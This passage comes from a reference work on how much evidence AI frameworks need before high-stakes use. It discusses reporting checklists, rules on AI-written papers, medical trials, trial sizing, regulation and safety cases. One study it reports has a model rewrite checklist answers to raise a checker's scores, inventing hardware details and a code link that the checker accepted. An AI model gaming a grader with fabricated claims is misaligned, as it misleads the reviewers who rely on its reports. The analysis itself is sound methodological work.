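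Without a comparison group, a before-and-after study can find a change that has nothing to do with the guideline. *Did the reporting of prognostic studies of tumour markers improve* examined REMARK, a reporting guideline for such studies. The average reporting score was 53.4% before the guideline and 57.7% among later papers that didn't cite it. This small gain came from a different mix of journals, since the averages in the four journals covered in both periods were 56.5% and 56.4%.

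The evidence from machine learning is weaker still. Pineau and colleagues found that 74.4% of accepted NeurIPS papers linked to code in 2019, compared with less than 50% in 2018. But code sharing was already becoming more common, and ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that only encouraged it. NeurIPS also introduced the checklist alongside a policy that expected code and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers, without testing their effects separately, so nobody can tell how much the checklist contributed.

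Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and those reviewers gave higher scores. But the checklist may be easier to complete for strong papers.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a later NeurIPS experiment that invited authors to send their papers to GPT-4, which compared each checklist answer with the text and suggested improvements. Authors submitted 184 papers a total of 234 times. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. Among 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The model told every author to improve at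 least 8 of the 15 answers, which is consistent with the complaints about strictness.

These authors volunteered, most of them skipped the final survey, and there was no control group. The study can therefore show that some authors liked the tool, but not that it made papers better. The changes they described were often to their checklist answers. Of 35 survey responses that named a planned change, 14 mentioned fuller justifications for those answers and six mentioned more detail about experiments, datasets or computing. When authors submitted the same paper twice and rewrote a justification, the new one was more than twice as long in over half of cases.

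### How a paper can pass with poor evidence

Few people check the answers on reporting checklists. In 2019, authors reported providing code for about 40% of NeurIPS submissions. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but reviewers often didn't look at the code even when they noticed it. They reported that code was available in 5,298 cases and looked at it in 2,255, or 43%. The problem seems to have lasted, judging by how much code was missing in Iversen and colleagues' audit of NeurIPS 2025 papers.

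A model that reads only the paper is a poor substitute for such an audit. Goldberg and colleagues had a second model rewrite the checklist justifications up to three times, using feedback from the assistant that checked them, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model had described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes as checkers, but they would also write more convincing justifications. Opening the link and running the code would show whether the code exists and works.

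Authors can avoid a checklist item by answering "N/A", even when it applies. In 2019, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of NeurIPS submissions, and for 89% they reported that they had described how they ran their experiments. Both must be true of at least 25% of submissions (36 + 89 − 100). A few of those papers may have had results that needed no error bars, but that is unlikely to explain a quarter of all submissions.

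The current template makes it easier to avoid a question by answering "N/A". It defines "N/A" as either "not applicable" or "not available", so authors who ran experiments without calculating confidence intervals can give the same answer as authors who only proved a theorem. The guidance on the error-bar question contradicts this by reserving "N/A" for papers without experiments. A separate answer, "applicable but not done", would remove the confusion.

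Answering "no" is also typically not grounds for rejection, as NeurIPS's 2026 handbook reminds reviewers. The template's example of an acceptable reason for leaving out error bars is that they would require too much computation. This leniency is meant to encourage honesty, since authors who expect to be punished for an honest "no" may write "yes". But a completed checklist therefore records what the authors did without showing that they met a standard, so readers have to look at the answers.

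Even a perfect set of checklist answers can describe a bad study. Suppose the invented benefits paper is revised to have a more modest abstract, include the code and prompts, and report the interval of 0.09 to 0.17 around its gain. It answers "no" on open data because the claimants' records are private, which NeurIPS accepts. These changes would not fix the weak baseline, the misleading average or the missing ablation. A detailed description of the data splits might show that the developers copied cases before choosing the test set, but only a reader who knows that this causes leakage would recognize the problem.

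Many questions are also written for papers about one model. NeurIPS asks whether a paper gives "all the training and test details", with data splits and training settings as examples. Researchers with a five-stage framework could answer "yes" with the fine-tuning in mind and never report the filter's threshold or how long caseworkers spent on each draft. The question about human participants asks for the full text of their instructions, which would help with the raters, but researchers may not think of caseworkers as participants.

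Answering every question for every stage would take 80 answers, and Hair and colleagues concluded from their own trial that shorter lists are generally better. A more practical fix is to answer stage by stage only where a missing stage would prevent a rerun, as with code and settings, and to add a few questions that current lists lack:

- What was the baseline, and how much computation and tuning did it get compared with the framework?
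- Which components did the authors switch off, alone and in combination?
- How did each part of the score change?
- Which stages involved people, and did they take part in the test?

These questions would expose most of the invented paper's problems, but given the *PLOS ONE* result, they would probably help little unless someone compared the answers with the paper.

### Screening papers without experiments

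A framework paper that reports no experiments can answer "N/A" to five of the 16 questions on the NeurIPS checklist, including those on error bars, code and computing resources. Checklists therefore have little effect on purely conceptual proposals. Two recent rules do affect some of these proposals, by restricting certain kinds of paper or AI-written text.

The first comes from arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In *Attention Authors*, published in October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and that language models had made them easy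 to produce. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, since routinely accepting such papers had never been its official policy.

In 2026, arXiv also began suspending authors for a year if they submit AI output they clearly haven't checked. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence might be a reference to a nonexistent paper, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in real experimental numbers. Unlike the rule on position papers, this one applies to papers that report results, and it could catch a framework paper with invented data if its authors left this kind of evidence in the text.

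The NeurIPS track for position papers went further in 2026 by requiring people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. On 2 June, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) announced that NeurIPS would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. NeurIPS asked for evidence that another 123 submissions had followed the rule.

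The organisers relied on Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and flags those that seem AI-written. They used passages of about 100 words and rejected papers in three groups:

| Share of passages flagged | Further condition | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected submission, or several solo papers including one above this threshold | 79 |
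| At least 50% | The authors had denied using AI or had not declared whether they used it | 22 |

The 123 submissions open to appeal had scores between 80% and 90%. Their authors could send in a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and checked it afterwards.

NeurIPS tested the detector before acting on it. Among 159 papers from a 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, none had half or more of its passages flagged. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, but other audits put the rate below 0.1%, and the test used longer passages, which are more likely to exaggerate AI use. The organisers also applied permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, and borderline ones, such as translation, to ten short samples, and the detector flagged none. At the 90% threshold, it caught only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, so the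 rule probably let some AI-written papers through.

BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* objects that this process is circular, because a high score makes an author's declaration look false, which then helps to justify rejection. That criticism applies to at most the 22 papers in the third group, since some of those authors had made no declaration. For the other 156, the main evidence was the score from a closed commercial detector, which the authors had to trust, with no ordinary right of appeal.

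Whether a person or a model wrote a framework paper is weak evidence of its quality. A person can write an untested proposal without any help, and a researcher who runs a sound factorial experiment might let a model write it up. The organisers argue that generated text can depart from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to do the checking. That is a good reason to protect reviewers, but it doesn't help a benefits agency judge whether a framework works.

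The rules also don't cover most framework papers. *FAIRTOPIA*, which proposes AI agents as guardians of fairness, has no experiments, so a moderator might class a paper like it as a position paper. *TRACE* presents a case study and the invented benefits paper has 500 test cases, so the rules probably wouldn't cover either, even though *TRACE*'s forecasts didn't match its own figures. NeurIPS's writing rule covers only the position track, while authors in the main track may use any writing tool as long as they take responsibility for the content.

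In its 2026 announcement of the position paper track, NeurIPS asks authors to support their positions with evidence and explains that in 2025 the organisers rejected many papers that effectively argued "our method is superior". Many framework papers make that argument. Their authors can still submit them to the main track, where reviewers are more likely to expect experiments.

arXiv's rule has costs for honest authors. Someone with a careful proposal must now wait for a journal or conference before posting it there, and loses the early criticism that might have improved it. The rule may also move weak papers elsewhere without reducing their number, as universities and other services still accept them. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited Stanford authors affected by the change to post their preprints there. On the suspensions, Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit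 AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv's staff can police so many submissions, and who points out that its mission is to share papers quickly, not to check their quality.

Peer review also misses problems. McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in many peer-reviewed papers on fluid equations. And a rule that applies only to papers without results gives authors a reason to add results, even from an experiment their framework is almost certain to pass.

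## Testing a framework where it will be used

All the evidence in the invented benefits paper comes from 500 stored cases, but its claim that "claimants receive fairer decisions" is about effectiveness. To test that claim, researchers need to observe what happens when ordinary caseworkers use the assistant on new cases, and to know what decisions similar claimants would have received without it.

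### How a gain can disappear at work

The people and cases where a framework is used may differ from those in the study. The developers might have trained the study's caseworkers themselves, and stored cases tend to be complete, whereas a new claim may arrive with half the payslips missing. If the filter keeps blocking refusal letters, a caseworker with a long queue may get around it by pasting the text into an ordinary template that the filter never checks. Other stages may not be carried out in practice, for instance if the rules require a caseworker to read every draft but the office allows only 20 seconds for each.

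Suppose the full framework cuts wrongful denials from 6% of claims to 4%, but only half the offices carry out all five stages and the rest see no improvement. The overall rate then falls only to 5%.

Companies use responsible AI tools and guidelines more than they once did, according to Deng and colleagues' review of 161 practitioner studies published up to August 2025. In studies from before 2022, many developers had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. In studies since 2023, many participants were already using such tools and adapting them to their own work.

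Practitioners don't always use fairness toolkits well. In a study by Balayn and colleagues that the review describes, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the metrics they had picked to defend their model. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex. That can leave the bias in place, because other data may reveal a person's sex.

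More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 found tools or guidance too abstract for real projects. Some teams that were short of time tested for bias only superficially, and practitioners in several studies feared that the process was becoming a box-ticking exercise. These counts show how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. Most of the studies also focused on traditional machine learning rather than generative AI. But the same complaints recur from 2019 to 2025, so anyone testing a framework is likely to encounter them.

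A company can also adopt a framework before it has a way to check whether staff follow it. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. In 2024, its responsible AI charter formally applied to all of them, but head office was still developing a way to assess compliance. A survey asking which units the charter covered would have counted every unit, whether or not it complied.

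Deng and colleagues want researchers to test such measures in the field and study how they work in combination. Medicine has done this for longer, and two of its best-known packages of measures looked much better in early studies than in later ones.

### Early treatment for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early goal-directed therapy is a six-hour package for treating it. Staff place a catheter in a large vein to monitor pressure and oxygen, then give fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach set targets. *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001), by Rivers and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of 263 patients at one emergency department. Of the patients who received the package, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those who received standard treatment.

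Random assignment made this much stronger evidence than most framework papers offer, but the trial was small and took place in a single hospital. The 95% interval for the 16-point difference runs from about 4 to 28 points. Even so, according to the commentary *Management of septic shock*, two professional societies recommended the package in guidelines from 2004 onwards, mainly because of this trial.

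Three larger trials followed. *Goal-directed resuscitation for patients with early septic shock* (Peake, Delaney and colleagues, 2014) reports ARISE, a trial conducted mostly in Australia and New Zealand. *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports ProMISe, conducted in England. The review *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* reports the results of the American trial, ProCESS.

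| Trial | Setting | Patients | Deaths with the package | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 2001 | 1 US hospital | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 31 US hospitals | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE, 2014 | 51 centres | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 English hospitals | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

(The first two rows count deaths in hospital, up to day 60 in ProCESS. The other two count all deaths within 90 days.)

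*Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) pooled the three later trials. Among 3,723 patients, 24.9% died with the package and 25.4% with usual care. The package could still lower the death rate to about 22% or raise it to about 28%, but a benefit like the one in 2001 is very unlikely. The package also led to more intensive care and higher costs.

One explanation is that usual care had improved. Every patient in ProMISe had started antibiotics before joining the trial, and most had received about two litres of fluid or more by around the time they joined. In the usual-care group, 24.6% died in hospital, a lower share than in the group that received the package in 2001. Mouncey and colleagues conclude that ordinary treatment had evolved over those 15 years. Their patients also seemed less ill on arrival, so better care may not explain the whole difference.

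*Early goal-directed therapy*, a commentary on ProCESS and ARISE, questioned whether these trials, whose patients were less severely ill, could be compared with the original. The package might still help the sickest patients, or hospitals where usual care is weaker. Rowan and colleagues checked both possibilities and found no benefit for patients in worse shock, or at hospitals that tended to use less fluid or fewer drugs to raise blood pressure. But hospitals that join trials may be better than average, so this doesn't settle whether the package would help at badly run ones.

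Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation, because staff in ProMISe followed the protocol for 86% to 95% of patients, depending on the measure. The original result may also have been partly luck, or due to something particular about that hospital, and nobody can now find out.

NIHR Evidence, a British research service, thinks some parts of the package probably help and belong in usual care, but it can't say which. ProCESS had a third group, whose simpler protocol didn't require the catheter, and 18.2% of those patients died. That comparison was useful, but separating the effects of the other parts would have required something closer to a factorial experiment.

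A framework's baseline can improve over time. An output filter that helped a 2024 model may add nothing to a 2026 model whose developers already trained it to avoid the same mistakes. An agency should therefore compare the framework with what its offices do now, even if the original comparison was fair.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results for more than 7,600 patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

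Without a control group, it's hard to know how much of this the checklist caused. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were recording their results, or the hospitals may have been improving anyway. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that results improved even though teams didn't complete every item, and describes a debate over whether to credit the checklist or the change in culture that came with it.

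Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate was 0.71% before adoption and fell by 8.5% of that figure, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, a later study of heart surgery. The fall was not statistically significant.

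A fall of 8.5% would bring the death rate to about 0.65%. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 0.01 percentage points to a fall of 0.13. The Ontario result is compatible with no effect or with nearly a fifth fewer deaths, which would matter a great deal across a province. A halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, is outside the interval.

There are several possible reasons for the difference:

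- Ontario's teams may not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported nearly complete compliance, but in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher, doubted those reports.
- Some hospitals may already have been making the same checks, so the formal list changed little.
- Three months may have been too short for teams to change how they worked together.
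- Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which may miss complications that researchers on the ward would have noticed.
- The earlier study may have exaggerated the benefit.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. A Scottish study described in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery. That comparison helps to rule out a general improvement in hospitals as the cause, but Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the fall.

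Organisers in South Carolina concluded that the checklist would work only if surgical teams changed their behaviour. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, they offered hospitals a twelve-part programme to help with this. If a framework paper reports good results from its authors' own team, it should also describe the training and support that team received, because another organisation may adopt the framework's stages without that help.

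### The Epic sepsis model

In AI, too, a model was widely adopted before there was good evidence for it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Outside researchers then tested it on patients at other hospitals (external validation), and one influential study was published in 2021.

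These studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model was worse than guessing in at least one setting.

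One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better in all four systems. These results roughly agree with Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

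The new version is clearly more accurate, but hospitals still can't assume it will work the same way everywhere. The University of Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14 to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, while Emory Healthcare could wait for a score of 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

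The analysis also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study shows that the new version predicts sepsis better, but not that patients benefit, because it did not examine whether fewer patients died.

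The benefits assistant could create the same problem. If caseworkers see its drafts before they decide, they may agree with a wrong draft they would not have written themselves. An evaluation that treats their decisions as correct would then count the error as a success.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

The safest first test is to run the framework silently. The assistant drafts a decision on each new claim, but caseworkers never see the draft and decide as they do now. Independent experts later judge both decisions without knowing which is which. This shows how the assistant handles current claims with the information available at the time, and its mistakes can't harm any claimant.

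Silent running also helps find serious errors. If experts find no errors of a particular kind in 1,000 drafts, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But the test covers only the first four stages, because nobody reviews the drafts before making a real decision. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on its alerts. An agency that hasn't yet adopted a framework doesn't have this problem.

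The next step is a limited pilot, perhaps in two offices, where caseworkers use the assistant and a second person checks every denial before it goes out. The agency can learn how long each review takes, how often the filter blocks a good draft, and how staff respond when that happens. Before the pilot starts, the agency should decide what would stop it, such as a wrongful denial that the second person nearly missed.

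A pilot is usually too small to measure a framework's benefit. With 200 claims in the pilot and 200 elsewhere, wrongful denial rates of 4% and 6% would mean eight wrongful denials in the pilot and 12 elsewhere. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 points lower in the pilot to about 2 points higher.

Measuring the framework's benefit over current practice requires a randomised trial. Randomising individual claims would be simplest, but randomising whole offices avoids most of the spillover between the two groups. If claims were randomised, the same caseworkers would handle both groups. Someone who learns from the assistant to check for irregular wages might then start doing so on every claim, which would hide part of the benefit.

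If the agency can train only a few offices at a time, it can use a stepped rollout, in which all offices start with current practice and switch to the framework in random order. Offices that have switched can then be compared with those still waiting, which helps separate the framework's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new benefit rules. Ontario's hospitals did not adopt the checklist in random order, so the researchers mainly had to compare each hospital with its own past. A drawback of stepped rollouts is that the analysis depends more heavily on assumptions about how results change over time.

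### How many claims the trial needs

Suppose that the agency wants to detect a fall in wrongful denials from 6% of claims to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the framework has no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If the trial assigns individual claims, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860 claims.

Assigning offices requires more, because claims from the same office tend to have similar results. They share managers, habits and local employers. The intra-group correlation measures this similarity, and is 0 if two claims from one office are no more alike than two from different offices. With 50 claims per office and a correlation of 0.02, the agency has to multiply the number of claims by

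1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98.

Each group then needs about 3,680 claims, or 74 offices, because even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the size of the trial.

Collecting more claims from each office reduces the number of offices needed, but only up to a point. With 200 claims per office, the trial would still need 47 offices in each group, and about 9,300 claims instead of 3,680. It would need at least 38 offices per group no matter how many claims each one supplied. An agency with only 30 offices in total would have to look for a larger effect, or assign caseworkers or individual claims to the groups instead of whole offices and accept some spillover.

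Partial use requires an even larger trial. If half the offices skip stages and the overall rate falls only to 5%, each group needs about 8,160 claims with individual assignment, or more than 320 offices of 50 claims each. Fixing the problem during the pilot usually costs less than running a trial large enough to detect the remaining benefit.

The agency also has to decide who counts as wrongly denied. Successful appeals are a poor measure because many people never appeal, and a more polite refusal letter might lead even fewer to do so. Independent experts should review the decisions without knowing which offices used the framework. To find wrongful denials, they need to read only the denied claims, which would be about 2,200 of the trial's 7,360 if offices deny 30%. They should also check a sample of approvals, since an assistant could avoid wrongful denials by approving every claim.

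A trial like this can be short, which addresses the common objection that AI changes too fast for one. If each office decides 50 claims a month, 148 offices could supply the cases in one month, though training and expert review would add some time. The agency can keep the same model for that period. If it has to change models, it should do so in both groups where possible and record the date.

### Finding out why it worked or didn't

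Complex interventions are packages whose parts interact with each other and with their setting. The UK Medical Research Council's guidance on them advises researchers to study how a package works as well as whether it works. To study how it works, researchers use a process evaluation, which records what staff did, how people responded, and what else was happening at the time.

Suppose the invented trial finds no difference in wrongful denials. There are at least three possible reasons, each calling for a different response. If the logs show that caseworkers approved most drafts within 20 seconds, human review barely took place, and the agency could try again with more staff. If caseworkers reviewed every draft carefully and still missed the errors, the framework itself needs to change. If the other offices had started double-checking their denials during the trial, usual practice may have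 caught up with the framework, as it seems to have done with sepsis.

The ProMISe researchers could largely rule out poor implementation as an explanation because they had measured how closely staff followed the protocol. In Ontario, it remained a possible explanation because there were doubts about the hospitals' own reports. The agency should therefore record the time spent on each draft, the edits, and every case where staff bypassed the filter. It can interview staff to find out why they did so.

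Measuring people's work can change how they do it, though. Mouncey and colleagues collected data on the usual-care group afterwards, so that collecting it would not affect treatment. The agency could do the same by using records its offices already keep, at least for the offices without the framework.

The main analysis should keep every office in its assigned group, whatever its staff did. Comparing offices that followed every stage with those that didn't is unreliable, because well-run offices are more likely to follow the stages and would probably make fewer mistakes anyway. In the heart-surgery study, using the checklist was associated with 62% fewer deaths, but teams may be more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are already at greater risk.

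### Monitoring after the rollout

A successful trial covers one version of the framework under one set of rules. Afterwards, the developers may update the model, Parliament may change who is entitled to benefits, and staff who have seen many good drafts may stop reading them closely.

The agency can watch for this by asking experts to review a random sample of denials each month. If it denies 30% of claims, a wrongful-denial rate of 4% means that about 27 of every 200 denials are wrong, compared with 40 at the old rate of 6%. If the rate were still 4%, chance alone would produce 40 or more wrongful denials in fewer than one month in 100, so a sample of 200 should reveal a complete loss of the benefit. It could easily miss a smaller loss, or one confined to a small group of claimants, so the agency should also combine the results over several months and check them for each group.

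Monitoring can show that the error rate has stayed at 4%, but not that the framework is still the reason, because a newer model might achieve 4% without the other stages. When the agency makes a major change, it can run the simpler system on the same cases, without using its outputs, to find out whether the framework still needs all five stages.

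## Setting the evidence required before high-stakes use

How much evidence a framework needs depends on what people plan to do with it and on what happens to claimants if it doesn't work. It is reasonable to ask for a randomised trial across 148 offices before an agency lets the invented framework handle every claim, but not before a researcher discusses it in a seminar.

### A graded standard

The standard below is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or journal has adopted it. It covers four uses:

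- **Discussion** means citing the paper, teaching it or designing the next study.
- **A low-stakes pilot** is one where mistakes cost little and staff can easily undo them. Silent running counts, because nobody acts on the drafts.
- **A high-stakes pilot with human fallback** affects real people, but a person checks every case and can decide it without the system.
- **High-stakes reliance** begins when the organisation drops that check or could no longer cope without the system.

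Each use must also meet the requirements for the uses to its left.

| | Discussion | Low-stakes pilot | High-stakes pilot with human fallback | High-stakes reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Untested claims worded as proposals | An efficacy claim limited to the tested conditions | A stated use and a limit on serious harm, both fixed beforehand | A full safety case, reviewed by outsiders |
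| Scores | A definition of any score | Separate results for each part | Agreement with expert judgement, checked for each main group of people | A direct measure of the outcome that matters, such as wrongful denials |
| Baselines | A description of any baseline | The same model without the framework | A plain system with equal resources, and current practice | Current practice, in a randomised trial or an equally convincing comparison |
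| Components | A description of each | Ablations of those that are easy to switch off | Tests of whether the main safeguards miss the same cases | Evidence that staff use the safeguards properly in ordinary work |
| Reruns | None | Repeated runs by the authors, with intervals | A rerun of the main comparison by an outside team | A replication with new cases from another site |
| Field results | None | None beforehand, but a log of errors during the pilot | Enough silent running to support the limit on harm | Trial results, followed by monitoring |
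| What counts as failure | The paper claims results it doesn't have | The gain vanishes in repeated runs, or mistakes prove hard to undo | Serious harm could exceed the limit, or reviewers miss planted errors | No clear benefit over current practice, or serious harm to any group |

The standard doesn't require a full factorial experiment, even for reliance, because an agency that will always use all five stages together doesn't need to know how much each one contributes. But it does need to know whether the filter and the caseworkers miss the same drafts, because its safety case depends on that.

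Human fallback is the requirement that organisations could most easily meet on paper but not in practice. Caseworkers who have 20 seconds for each draft cannot act as a fallback, even if the agency describes them as one. One practical check is to switch the assistant off for a day and see whether the office can still decide its cases.

The agency should set the limit on serious harm before seeing any results. The framework's designers can measure how often the assistant fails, but they have no authority to decide how many failures claimants should have to accept.

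### How existing standards compare

The closest existing model is the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022) from NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments and technologies. It covers evidence that a product does what it is meant to do and evidence of its economic impact. In the first edition, products in higher tiers needed more evidence. According to *NICE Adopts Evidence Standards* (2018), a summary by the law firm Covington, a tier 1 product could meet the minimum standard by having a plausible way of working that people in the field considered useful. At tier 3b, best practice was a high-quality randomised study in a relevant British setting that used a relevant comparison and showed a consistent benefit to patients.

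NICE also allows for products that don't yet have such evidence. *Section D* of its framework covers programmes that pilot a technology to test its effectiveness. NICE assumes that these products have already been through design, development and validation. The two pilots in the table above have the same purpose. The framework's main weakness is that health service buyers can ignore it, since NICE makes clear that it is voluntary.

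The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems mostly concern process and documentation. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias, test the system, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. They don't have to show that people fare better with the system than without it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits, so it would probably cover the invented assistant.

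These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed uses such as benefits will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A provider that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply, but only one standard had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work.

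Since 2 December 2026, a much stricter provision of the same regulation has banned providers from marketing systems in the EU that foreseeably generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters, and treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harm. Meeting that standard requires evidence that a set of components works, which many framework papers lack.

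The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends measuring risks but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. California's SB-53, by contrast, legally requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may encourage companies to promise less, because vague commitments are hard to break.

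| Standard | Binding? | Does it demand evidence of effect? |
|---|---|---|
| NICE framework | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: tests of the system, but no comparison of outcomes |
| EU ban on systems that generate abusive sexual images | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, where a provider relies on safeguards |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | No | No, though it recommends measurement |
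| California's SB-53 | Yes | No, it mainly requires publication |

An agency could therefore meet every high-risk duty in the AI Act and still not know whether its claimants get fairer decisions.

### Linking evidence to a claim with a safety case

A safety case sets out why particular test results justify a particular use, so that others can check the reasoning.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. The claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the assistant is safe enough to draft decisions in these two offices". The evidence is the test results and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Framework papers tend to be weakest in their arguments.

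Two of the argument types that Lee and colleagues catalogue are especially tempting in framework papers. The first is that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it follows the framework, and no system that follows the framework poses such a risk. This argument is valid, but its second premise is what the framework paper was supposed to establish. The second is that the whole system is safe because each layer of protection meets its own criteria. This argument is invalid because layers that pass separately can work badly together or fail on the same cases.

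Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so they measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 2.8% for a person paired with GPT-4o and 3.0% for two people. Both rates were below a preset limit of 5%, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

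Laying out the argument makes its gaps easy to find:

- Consistency is not correctness. A person and a model that both favour well-known suppliers would agree with each other and treat small firms unfairly.
- The claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but the only result with a figure is inconsistency.
- Lee and colleagues define the 5% limit as the largest acceptable increase over the human rate, then compare it with the AI's rate itself. By their definition, a system with 8% inconsistency would pass as no worse than people with 3%.
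- They don't explain why 5% is the right limit under either reading.

Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses in 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. Acceptance criteria were often vague, many studies didn't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and no more than 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release. A safety case can't make up for weak evidence, but it lets readers see which step of the argument to dispute.

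### Showing that a serious failure is rare

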